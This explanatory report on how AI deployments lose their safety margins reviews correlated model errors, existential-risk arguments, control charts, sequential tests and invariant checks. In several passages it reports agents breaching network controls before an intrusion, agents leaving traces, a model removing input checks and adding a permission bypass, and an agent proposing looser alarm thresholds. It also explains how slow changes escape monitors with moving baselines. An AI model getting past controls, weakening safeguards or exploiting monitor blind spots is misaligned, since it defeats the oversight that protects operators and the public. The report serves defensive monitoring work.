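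Using models from different developers may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models with the same developer or base architecture, and also among more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, but in their data leading models from different developers were about as correlated (0.42) as Google's Gemini models were with each other (0.40). Pairing a leading model with a weaker open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, reduced the correlation to 0.07. However, a mixed panel of 11 models was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of automated judge, so the problem may not be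 limited to language models.

Models can also share a mistake because they read the same misleading information. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI agents on reviewing code with known bugs. The agents opened the right file 95.6 percent of the time but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent of runs. In one task, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the change's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. When an agent writes both a change and its description, it can pass its misunderstanding to every reviewer, including humans.

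A reviewer from another developer sometimes helps. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had two models write solutions to 116 programming problems, then review them and rewrite them where necessary, without running the code. GPT-5.5 failed 33 problems. It fixed 21 of them when reviewing its own work, while Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 26. But Claude Opus 4.7 failed only ten problems, and each reviewer fixed three of those. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's working solutions. So an independent reviewer added little for the stronger writer, at least when the reviewer was the weaker model.

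These experiments involve judging text and code, so they are only indirect evidence about safeguards. A sensor in a pipe doesn't rely on written descriptions, so it probably shares few mistakes with a language model. But if an agent sets the sensor's threshold, the sensor can miss the same problems the agent does.

### Drift by AI agents compared with drift by people

People caused the drift at NASA and Alaska Airlines, so a safety margin can disappear without AI agents. The comparison below relies partly on reasoning because the evidence is uneven. For example, researchers have measured the correlation of errors much more thoroughly than how well agents preserve the purpose of a safeguard.

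| | People | AI agents | Probably safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Years, as at Alaska Airlines | Possibly days or weeks | People |
| Number of changes | Limited by staff time | Tens of thousands a day at a large developer | People |
| Correlation | Shared training and pressure, but different minds | Copies can repeat one mistake everywhere | People |
| Memory of a safeguard's purpose | Can recall unwritten reasons until they leave or forget | Can read all written reasons, but miss unwritten ones | Unclear |
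| Completeness of logs | Reasons often missing | Can record every change automatically | Agents |
| Ease of reversal | Slow for equipment and habits, quick for software | Quick for software settings | Agents, slightly |

Faster and more numerous changes leave less time to notice drift. A company that reviews a whole deployment once a year might have caught drift as slow as Alaska's, but the same yearly review could miss an agent's entire path from a safe configuration to a dangerous one. Agents can also check safeguards far more often than people would, so speed is a disadvantage only if the company uses it solely to make changes.

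Kohli's data suggest that people are more independent of one another than models are. On the same sentences, human annotators were equivalent to 5.79 independent judges, compared with 2.18 for the models. This comparison overstates people's independence because Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 annotators as correct, so a mistake that most of them shared would not have been counted. Staff in one organisation are also less independent than strangers answering a survey, because they share managers and deadlines.

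An agent can search ten years of records before it changes a threshold, which few engineers would do. The search helps only if somebody recorded the reason for the threshold. An agent reading Alaska Airlines' files would have found no recorded reason for several of the longer greasing intervals, and might have learned more from a retired mechanic.

Agents have the clearest advantage in record-keeping, because software can log every change and the information the agent had at the time. The reason an agent gives may still be inaccurate, and a log of 30,000 changes a day is useful only to someone who can search it. Drift can also weaken the logs themselves, as when the retailer cut its records to a tenth.

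The advantage in reversal comes mainly from software, since an engineer can restore an old setting just as easily. It also shrinks as later changes come to depend on earlier ones. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts that companies will let agents fix faults without approval, and that one day the agents will make a complex fault worse before anyone calls a person. Staff would then have to understand both the original fault and the agents' attempted repairs, perhaps while the agents are still making more. They might not know which changes to reverse, even if every change could be reversed.

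### Kasirzadeh's two kinds of existential risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that gradual damage could threaten humanity as a whole. The paper distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A *decisive* risk is that of an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system pursuing the wrong goal. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

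In the decisive case, a single system quickly reaches almost every part of society and becomes harder to stop as it gains power. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems cause local damage that spreads through particular connections, such as from financial markets to politics. Each disruption leaves society less able to absorb the next.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have already weakened institutions when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered from the blackout, but in this one markets crash, people no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

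Kasirzadeh's argument resembles drift in a deployment. Resilience corresponds to the safety margin, and as it erodes, a disturbance that was once survivable becomes disastrous. But the argument concerns the economy, politics and the military, and several of the disruptions in the scenario are deliberate attacks rather than changes a competent reviewer would have approved. *Engineering a Safer World* is closer to the case of a single deployment. It applies the ideas of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to loss of control over AI, which it treats as an unfolding process, sometimes a vicious cycle, and it looks for weaknesses in the systems around a model, such as monitoring.

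Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that disruption can spread than that it can be permanent. To the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to build better monitoring. That may be right, but it gives no further reason to expect a collapse.

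Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version, accumulative *catastrophic* risk, which is easier to defend for drift in deployments. A failure at a waterworks could poison a city without endangering civilisation. Harm on a much larger scale would require many deployments to lose their safety margins together and then face the same trigger. Heavy reliance on a few models makes this conceivable, because one model could advise thousands of organisations to relax the same safeguard, but nobody has shown that this is happening.

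### Kapoor and Narayanan's case for established methods

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can keep AI under control largely by extending existing methods. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends several from safety engineering and computer security. A *fail-safe* puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and a *circuit breaker* stops a system that crosses a threshold. *Least privilege* gives each user or program only the access it needs. The essay also recommends audits, redundancy, and designs that let people undo a system's actions.

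The essay discusses Kasirzadeh's distinction and argues that systemic harms, such as inequality and the erosion of trust, deserve more attention than a sudden AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these systemic harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

Their methods address all three conditions for catastrophe, though unequally. Undo functions and strict access limits work well against irreversible actions. If an agent physically can't exceed a safe dose, it can't poison anyone, however far the other settings drift. Least privilege can also keep an agent from changing its own safeguards. But access limits are themselves settings, and people may loosen them for good reasons. For example, the retailer's agent proposed delaying the circuit breaker, which automatically stops refunds, to two hours.

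Having several safeguards helps only if they fail independently. An audit could reveal that all of them had weakened if auditors examined them together and compared them with the company's original requirements. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect human approval of every action to make up for weakened safeguards. They argue that the person usually ends up approving actions without scrutiny, or the company loses to a less safe competitor.

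In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan revised parts of their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They maintain that known methods would have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face. But they write that controlling agents is "not a solved problem" and will require new research, usable tools and standards for how companies are run. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

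That admission matters for drift because a deployment is just as exposed when a company gradually relaxes a precaution as when it never adopts it. The existence of good methods is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, and Kapoor and Narayanan recognise this in their call for organisational standards.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a more basic objection to the original essay. It disputes that control is enough without alignment, which means giving a model the right aims. The dispute matters less for drift, in which nobody intends the harm, but it would affect the five-safeguard calculation. A model that wanted to cause harm would look for commands that every safeguard misses, so average miss rates would no longer measure the danger.

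Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that dangerous behaviour becomes visible early. The agents in this year's incidents were bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce. Across many deployments, drift may well become visible early too, because some deployments will fail where little is at stake and others can learn from them. A single deployment may give no such warning, since its first failure could come after its safety margin has gone. Warnings also help only if people act on them, and NASA had been finding damaged O-rings for more than four years when it lost Challenger.

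## Detecting slow change with control charts and sequential tests

Machines wear out slowly, so factories had to detect gradual deterioration long before software teams did. In the 1920s the American physicist Walter Shewhart invented the *control chart*, which plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement moves too far from a reference value. For an AI deployment, the measurement could be each new version's score on a safety test, or the hourly share of refunds that a monitor flags.

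### Why single readings react slowly

Shewhart's basic chart tests each reading separately. It raises an alarm when a reading lies more than three standard deviations from the reference, where the standard deviation is the typical size of the random variation between readings. If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs about once in 370 readings.

The three-sigma chart detects large shifts quickly but is slow to detect small ones. If the true average falls by one standard deviation and stays there, a reading has to fall another two standard deviations by chance to set off the alarm. This happens about 2.3 percent of the time, so the alarm takes 44 readings on average. Meanwhile, about 84 percent of readings fall below the reference. Anyone looking at the whole series would see that something had changed, but the alarm rule tests each reading separately.

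The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example in which the average rises by 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading. All eight later readings are above the reference, but none is high enough to set off the alarm.

### Adding up small shortfalls

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published the *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they amount to strong evidence. Let z<sub>t</sub> be the amount by which reading t falls short of the reference, in standard deviations. The sum S starts at zero, and after each reading it becomes

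S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + z<sub>t</sub> − k).

The chart raises an alarm when S<sub>t</sub> > h. The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from accumulating, because a shortfall smaller than k makes the sum go down. The threshold h sets how much evidence the alarm requires. The best k is half the size of the shift the engineer most wants to catch (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5, which suits a shift of one standard deviation. After such a shift, the sum grows by an average of 0.5 per reading, so it passes 5 after about ten readings. In the textbook's example, a CUSUM chart for detecting rises raises the alarm at the fifth reading after the change.

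*Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains why the sum can't go below zero. With a plain running total, a surgeon who had done unusually well for a year would build up a credit, and a later decline would go unnoticed until it had used up that credit. The zero floor discards the credit. People who treated 24 successful Shuttle flights as a reason for confidence were in effect keeping a running total without a floor.

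The *exponentially weighted moving average* chart, which Roberts introduced in 1959, is an alternative. It plots

E<sub>t</sub> = λz<sub>t</sub> + (1 − λ)E<sub>t−1</sub>.

With λ = 0.2, the latest reading has a weight of 20 percent, the one before it 16 percent, the one before that 12.8 percent, and so on. Averaging cancels much of the random variation, so the chart can raise an alarm when E is only about 0.98 standard deviations from the reference.

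Engineers compare charts by their *average run length*, the average number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real shift. The textbook gives these figures for charts that watch for both rises and falls:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | Weighted average (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
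| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the three-sigma chart and gives fewer false alarms. The three-sigma chart is slightly faster for large shifts, so engineers often run both. A chart that detects only falls, as the CUSUM formula above does, gives about half as many false alarms as the table shows.

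The retailer in the running example could have dealt with its false alarms in March, and kept much more of its safety margin, by using a CUSUM chart instead of raising the hourly threshold from 1 to 3 percent. If a fault later held the flagged share at 2.5 percent for months, the 3 percent threshold would never trigger an alarm. With 1,000 refunds an hour and a reference of 1 percent, the usual share of false flags at that time, a CUSUM chart would raise the alarm in the second hour. It would also give a false alarm only every few weeks, compared with ten a day under the 1 percent threshold.

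### How the baseline affects the alarm

The earlier example shows how much the reference matters. In it, a deployment starts with a 95 percent pass rate on a 1,000-item safety test and loses 0.3 points with every update. The standard deviation of the score at launch is about 0.69 points, so each update adds about 0.44 standard deviations to the total loss. The table shows which update would set off each alarm if the scores had no random variation.

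| Reference | Weighted average | CUSUM | Three-sigma chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch version | 5th | 6th | 7th |
| Average of all earlier versions | 7th | 8th | 13th |
| Average of the last ten versions | 7th | 8th | Never |
| Previous version | Never | Never | Never |

When each update is compared with the launch version, even the crudest chart raises an alarm by the seventh update, after a total loss of 2.1 points. No chart raises an alarm when each update is compared with the previous version, because each loss is smaller than CUSUM's allowance. With random variation, CUSUM would eventually raise an alarm in the last row too, but typically only after dozens of updates. In this example, keeping a fixed baseline helps much more than choosing a better chart.

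A baseline that averages the last ten versions lags behind the current version, so CUSUM can still detect a steady decline. But if nobody responds and the decline stops after 20 updates, the average catches up ten updates later. The chart then shows a deployment that fails 11 percent of its safety test as normal.

Software can introduce a moving reference without anyone deciding to use one. The Page–Hinkley test is the best-known version of CUSUM in machine learning, and common implementations compare each reading with the average of all readings so far. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that the machine-learning literature sets the reference differently from the quality-control literature, and that it contains little about the normal variation of a process.

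A fixed reference also has to be accurate. If the launch score comes from a single run of 1,000 items, it will be at least 0.69 points too high about one time in six. An unchanged deployment would then look at least one standard deviation worse than at launch, and CUSUM would raise a false alarm within about ten updates on average. The team can avoid this by testing the launch version on many more items than it uses for later versions. The textbook recommends wider limits when the reference values are estimates. In its example with 100 initial readings, the limits of the weighted-average chart must be about 15 percent wider to give the intended rate of false alarms with 90 percent confidence.

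### Bristol and Shipman

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) uses real data to work out when a close relative of CUSUM would have flagged the deaths in two British medical scandals. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, an unusually high share of babies died after heart surgery. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered more than 200 patients before his arrest in 1998.

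A *sequential probability ratio test* compares two hypotheses, such as a normal death rate and a doubled one. After each patient, it adds a score for how strongly the outcome favours one over the other, until the total crosses a boundary. Risk adjustment makes the score depend on how ill the patient was, so that a surgeon doesn't set off the alarm just by taking the hardest cases. *Debate* gives a formula for a risk-adjusted CUSUM, in which p is the patient's expected chance of dying and R is the factor by which the odds of death have risen in the change the chart is designed to detect. A death adds log[R / (1 − p + Rp)] to the total and a survival adds log[1 / (1 − p + Rp)], which is negative. With R = 2, a death adds 0.60 if the patient had a 10 percent chance of dying, but only 0.29 if the chance was 50 percent.

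For Bristol, Spiegelhalter and colleagues used data from 1984 to 1995 on heart operations on children under one. The test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 national register of heart surgery came out. For Shipman, they used deaths among patients aged 65 and over from 1979 to 1997. The alarm would have come in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and whom they compared him with. They also tested a team of heart surgeons in London and found no significant deviation from the expected results.

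The 12-year range for Shipman shows that mathematics alone does not settle when a chart should raise an alarm. An alarm in 1985 could have saved many lives, while one in 1997 would have come only a year before his arrest. The researchers called their boundaries reasonable, but they chose them after both scandals had become public, when nobody had to decide whether to investigate a doctor because of a chart.

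Hospitals have since used such charts as events happen. The inquiry into the Bristol deaths commissioned analyses that led to a national alert system at Imperial College London. Since 2007, the system has applied CUSUM monthly to death rates for 122 diagnoses and procedures at general hospitals across England. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, by researchers who run the system, its alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care. People assess each alert before sending it to the hospital, which then has to find the cause.

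### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

Any CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm, since its average run length only limits how often false alarms happen. For some decisions, such as shutting down a deployment, a team may want to limit the chance of *ever* acting on a false alarm.

Ordinary significance tests don't work for ongoing monitoring because each look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* describes a simulated trial of a treatment with no effect, in which researchers who checked the results ten times at the usual 5 percent threshold had a 19 percent chance of a false positive. A stricter threshold for each look brings this back to 5 percent, but only if they fix the number of looks in advance, which a team can't do when it monitors a deployment with no planned end.

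Newer sequential tests allow repeated checking by treating the test as a bet. Suppose someone starts with $1 and bets that the deployment now fails more than 5 percent of its safety items. Each failure multiplies the money by 1.95, and each pass multiplies it by 0.95. If the true failure rate is 5 percent, the bet is fair, since 0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 1. If the rate is lower, the bet loses money on average. In either case, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, however often the team checks. So if it reaches $20, the team can conclude that the failure rate has risen above 5 percent, with a lifetime risk of false alarm of at most 5 percent.

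After 20 updates, the deployment in the safety-test example fails 11 percent of its items, and the money would typically reach $20 after little more than 100 items. After only one update, the failure rate is 5.3 percent. The same bet would then lose money, and even the best bet for detecting so small an increase would need about 32,000 items. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the same general pattern for one such method, which takes longer to detect less harmful changes.

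Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used this kind of statistics to build a monitor meant to ignore harmless changes, such as a new mix of customers whom the model serves just as well. Before launch, the team measures the model's error rate and calculates an upper limit on the true rate. It also chooses a tolerance, for example one percentage point. After launch, the team keeps recalculating a lower limit on the current error rate, using a method designed so that all these lower limits hold simultaneously. The monitor warns the team when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance. If the true increase stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever getting a warning is at most a level the team has chosen.

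The guarantee holds even if the data keep changing, but the monitor then tracks the average error rate since launch. Good early results can therefore offset later errors, an effect that CUSUM's zero floor prevents. If a model makes errors in 5 percent of its first 100,000 cases and in 10 percent after that, its average passes 6 percent only after another 25,000 cases. Somebody also has to establish the right answer for at least some cases. The retailer would have to investigate a sample of refunds, because the monitor's flags alone don't show which refunds were wrong.

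To avoid the credit, a team can start a new test at every reading, so that some test always begins close to the moment of change. In *E-detectors* (2022), Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo turn this into a general method. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes the method as an extension of CUSUM in which each test covers one possible starting point of the change. In one version, the team places a new $1 bet at every reading and raises an alarm when the bets are together worth more than, say, $10,000. If nothing has changed, false alarms come at least 10,000 readings apart on average. The team gives up the lifetime guarantee but responds faster to changes that begin late.

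### Monitoring language models and agents

Betting methods suit language models because they assume little about the data. Classical charts often use thresholds calculated from a simple, known distribution of readings. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) calls this impractical for free text.

Many companies have one AI model, the judge, score another's answers and watch the average score. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) points out that the judge can change too, for instance when its supplier releases a new version. If the average score falls, the company can't tell whether its product got worse or the judge got stricter. A more lenient judge can also hide a real decline.

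Li's solution is to compare the judge against a fixed baseline. The company keeps a set of old answers that people have scored and regularly has the current judge rescore them. The answers and human scores stay fixed, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed. The company uses a betting test to detect changes in that gap.

Li compared this test with two alternatives on simulated streams of 1,200 items, built from real answers and scores. The table shows the results when the judge changed from one version of Google's Gemini to another, which raised most scores slightly.

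| Method | False alarms, assistant answers | Change detected, assistant answers | False alarms, summaries | Change detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test repeated at every reading | 75% | 73% | 67% | Not comparable |
| Page–Hinkley, calibrated on unchanged streams | 8% | 8% | 3% | 40% |
| Betting test | 3% | 97% | 3% | 83% |

The repeated ordinary test, which Li describes as standard practice in industry, raises so many false alarms that its detections are weak evidence of a change. On the assistant answers, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the judge had changed. The calibrated Page–Hinkley test raised few false alarms but missed most of the changes.

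The betting test needs enough fixed answers to work. In another experiment, Li simulated a judge that suddenly became much harsher. With 200 fixed answers and a rescoring after every fifth item, the system never attributed the judge's change to the product on the assistant answers. With 50 fixed answers and a rescoring after every twentieth item, it reported that the product had got worse in 98 of 120 runs. That was true in 50 of those runs, but in the other 48, a company that acted on the result would have rolled back a healthy product.

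A fixed baseline is harder to keep when agents are supposed to learn. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated five agents based on GPT-4o-mini that asked one another 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. Agents that never updated their memories fell to about 20 percent accuracy on those ten. Agents that did update them stayed much more accurate, but their learning repeatedly set off alarms on a chart with a fixed baseline.

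When Helm and colleagues recalculated the reference from the latest 200 steps, most of these alarms disappeared. But they also proved that such a chart can detect a lasting shift only while the reference still includes readings from before the shift. Once 200 steps have passed since the shift, the chart is no more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had happened. CUSUM has the same weakness when its reference moves, and someone could exploit it to change the agents' behaviour unnoticed by making the change slowly.

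Neither chart can distinguish learning from deterioration, so a person has to make that judgment. A team can keep the fixed reference, investigate each alarm, and replace the reference only after establishing that the change was an improvement. If the team also adds up the loss each replacement may have caused, as in Lonkar's method, the total loss stays limited.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM on a much shorter timescale, tracking surprising readings in an agent's activity records to catch a failure before the task ends. This could stop an individual failure, but it would reveal drift across months of updates only if someone also tracked how often the alarm went off.

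### False alarms and blind spots

A deployment has many properties worth watching, and each additional chart adds false alarms. If a team runs 100 independent CUSUM charts, each with a false alarm every 465 readings on average, it will get a false alarm about every five readings. Staff will soon stop investigating them, or an agent will propose looser thresholds, as the retailer's did. Raising the threshold h from 5 to about 9.6 would bring the whole set back to one false alarm every 465 readings. The charts would then take about 20 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation instead of ten, a modest delay for a team watching 100 properties.

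Combining data into fewer charts also reduces false alarms and makes small changes easier to see. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, simulated a model whose accuracy dropped from 80 percent during a 100-turn conversation. With one conversation, accuracy had to drop by about 50 percentage points for the detectors to catch it reliably. With six conversations combined, they caught a drop of 20 points, and with 18, a drop of 10. But Li found that combining too much can hide a problem. When quality fell slightly in only one topic, a monitor of the overall average never detected it, while one that tested each topic separately did. It is probably best to combine many conversations of the same kind and keep different kinds separate.

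Charts can also look reassuring because they track the wrong thing. Şenol had three older models keep track of budgets, stock and similar records over 100 turns. Their accuracy fell from about 60 percent in the first five turns to about 10 percent after the twentieth. A company without the right answers would have to rely on other signs of quality, such as whether a model's reasoning is consistent and whether its repeated answers are similar. For GPT-4o-mini, consistency fell only from 0.54 to 0.47, and similarity rose from 0.94 to 0.98, because the model had settled on a wrong version of the records and reasoned from it consistently. The decline also began at the first turn, so the detectors had no healthy period to use as a reference. Şenol's models declined within single conversations, but a team that starts charting a deployment after months of drift would also lack a healthy reference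 period.

Harm that comes only from a combination of changes is the hardest kind for any chart to detect. A chart of the retailer's losses would have been flat from January to August, because the new settings raised only the worst possible loss, which records of outcomes do not show.

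## Testing the whole system against fixed requirements

Anyone could have calculated the retailer's worst possible loss from its settings. Tests of the whole system similarly check the current deployment against fixed requirements, regardless of what changed last.

### Invariants checked after every change

An *invariant* is a property that must hold after every change, such as "this network cannot reach the internet". A team writes the invariant as an automated check, which runs on the whole system whenever somebody proposes a change. If the check fails, the change does not take effect.

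The retailer could have required that refunds per hour, times the refund limit, times the hours before the automatic stop, never exceed $150,000. The March and May changes would have passed, at $12,500 and $100,000, but the June change would have failed at $400,000. The engineer would then have learned that a $200 limit would meet the requirement only with a timeout of 45 minutes or less. Such a check takes almost no effort to run, and it works even if everyone has forgotten the May change. It would not have stopped the August change, which did not change the worst case. To catch that one, the retailer would have needed another requirement, such as that staff can trace every refund to a conversation.

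Cloud-computing companies already check permissions like this. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), a *policy* specifies who may do what to which resource, and under what conditions. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe a tool that translates policies into logical formulas. A solver then looks for any request that a new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. If it proves that none exists, the result covers every possible request, including those nobody thought to test.

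AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* shows how to run such checks on every pull request. In one example, a policy lets employees start and stop only the machines labelled with their own names. A new version fails the check because it drops that condition. Another check rejects any policy that allows forbidden actions, such as switching off the audit log. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023), security teams can automatically approve policies that conform and spend their time on the others.

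A team can compare a new policy with the previous version or with a fixed reference policy that sets the most access anyone may have. Using the previous version as a moving baseline does less harm here than in tests of safety scores, because the check tolerates no increase in access. For successive versions A, B and C, if B allows nothing that A refuses, and C allows nothing that B refuses, then C allows nothing that A refuses. Drift starts when a person approves an exception, because the next version is then compared with the wider access, whereas a fixed reference policy stays the same.

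Permission checks can miss access that arises from several policies together. One policy might let a camera save pictures to a shared folder, and another might let a contractor read that folder, so the contractor can see the pictures. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) criticises earlier tools for analysing each policy in isolation. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*, by Xu, Guo and colleagues, describes a tool Amazon has since built that examines connected resources together. Amazon runs it periodically as part of its security reviews.

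There are also properties that no program can always check. *Verifying Reachability in Networks with Mutable Datapaths* (2016) notes that this is true of arbitrary invariants in networks whose devices change their behaviour based on earlier traffic. Its method therefore handles only narrower classes of invariants, such as those about which machines can reach which others. That is enough to check that a machine cannot reach the internet, even if one part of the network fails.

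A permission can also become inappropriate without changing. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that an agent can keep a permission long after the user's consent has lapsed, and that this usually goes undetected. Comparing versions of the policy would not reveal the problem.

### AI testers that try to break the invariants

Formal analysis shows what the rules allow, but the software may not enforce those rules. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents got past the company's network controls through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied software packages.

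In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that accidental security gaps often come from human error, from "several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks", or from changes to systems that don't look relevant to security. It concludes that establishing an invariant once is not enough, and that companies should have their own AI agents continually try to break the invariants to find gaps before attackers do. OpenAI is developing agents to do this for its research systems.

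A tester of this kind can find a dangerous combination that nobody listed in advance, and it should improve as models do. But if it fails to break an invariant, that is weak evidence that the invariant holds. For example, after OpenAI rebuilt the faulty service, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but agents soon got through again.

### How a security scanner can hide damage

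An automatic check can also give a team false confidence. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had the small model GPT-5-Nano revise short programs over ten rounds, using different tests to approve the revisions. One test was a *static analyser*, which searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it. It rejected any revision in which it found a new vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the first and last versions, looking for security problems that the analyser's rules didn't cover, such as missing safeguards.

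| Approval test | Series that ended with more serious vulnerabilities, by the analyser's count | Series that ended with more hidden security problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Static analyser | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests of whether the program works | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Both | 0% | 12.5% |
| The researchers' own method | 0% | 2.1% |

By its own count, the static analyser had solved the problem. But hidden degradation rose from 12.5 to 20.8 percent.

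The analyser missed this damage because it detects dangerous code but not the removal of protective code. When a user asked the model to simplify a program, it deleted a function that checked users' input. The database queries still had another protection, so they matched no dangerous pattern. When asked to add a shortcut for administrators, the model created a way to bypass the permission check.

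This doesn't explain why hidden damage became more common. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model took a passed scan as a sign that the code was safe and attempted larger rewrites. Their data offer little support for this, since the model changed slightly fewer lines with the analyser (71,348) than without it (71,998). Another possibility is that rejecting revisions with visible flaws favours those with flaws the analyser can't detect. The increase may also be due to chance, because it was only from 12 to 20 of 96 series. The safer conclusion is that the analyser didn't reduce hidden damage, although it made the record look perfect.

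The researchers' own method adds a list of protective functions and patterns that must remain. The reduction to 2.1 percent is hard to attribute to chance, but the system also rejected 39 percent of revisions and completed 77 percent of the tasks, whereas it completed all of them without an approval test.

The list also changes, because the system rebuilds it from the current code in every round. If the model keeps breaking a protection in changes that are eventually accepted, the system may downgrade that protection to a warning. NASA treated O-ring damage in much the same way. A team could avoid this by building the list from the launch version and letting only a person remove an entry.

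### Undoing changes singly and in groups

Testing invariants can show that a deployment has become unsafe without showing which changes are responsible. Ablation can help identify them. Engineers copy the current system, undo one change in the copy, run the same tests on both versions and compare the results. Then they restore the change and undo the next one. Anthropic was using ablation when it found the 3 percent drop in Claude Code's test results.

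Undoing one change at a time gives misleading results when changes interact. At the retailer, restoring the 15-minute timeout would cut the worst case from $400,000 to $50,000, saving $350,000. Restoring the $50 refund limit instead would save $300,000. Those savings add up to more than $400,000, so the blame can't sensibly be divided between the two changes. Starting from the January system, the longer timeout alone adds $87,500 and the higher limit alone adds $37,500, but together they add $387,500. The remaining $262,500 is their joint effect, which engineers can find only by testing all four combinations.

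Ablation of single changes is also poor at finding steady losses. In the earlier example of 20 updates that each caused a 0.3-point loss, undoing one would make a detectable difference only about 9 percent of the time. Undoing ten at once would make one about 75 percent of the time, but engineers would still have to work out which of the ten mattered.

The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable:

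| Changes | Pairs | All possible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 20 | 190 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 10<sup>30</sup> |

At ten minutes a test, trying every combination of 20 changes would take about 20 years. Testing a random sample of combinations is much faster. Suppose engineers build 200 versions and decide by coin toss whether to include each change in each version. For any pair of changes, about 50 versions will contain both, 50 will contain neither, 50 will contain only the first, and 50 will contain only the second. The 200 tests therefore provide evidence about all 190 pairs. At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, nine or ten harmless pairs would look harmful by chance, so the engineers should retest the pairs with the strongest evidence of harm.

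Sampling works less well for larger combinations. If harm requires five particular changes, about six of the 200 versions will contain them all. If it requires ten, the chance that at least one version contains them all is only 18 percent.

When an old version passes a test and the current one fails, engineers can test the version halfway between them and keep halving the interval. About ten tests are enough to find where the failure began among 1,000 changes. But this identifies only the change that made the test start failing. For the retailer, that would be the June refund limit, though the May timeout contributed just as much.

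Roy's system samples combinations of features before anything has failed. About half of its test scenarios combine two or more features, because parts that work separately often fail when combined. Another 30 percent test single features, and the rest test things the product can't yet do.

Ablation also works on an agent's stored memories. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses paired replays of a task to test whether memory changed the agent's behaviour. It records changes in the agent's next action separately from changes in security or task success, because a different action is not necessarily worse.

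The method's main drawbacks are the computing time it takes and the work of keeping old versions usable. Some changes can't be undone on their own because later changes depend on them. The quality of the test also limits how reliable the result can be.

### Monitors that read the whole history

A monitor that checks only an agent's latest action can miss a harmful sequence. An agent asked to share customer feedback might read customers' emails, save the details to a file and send a summary outside the company. Each action fits the task, but the file may contain private data.

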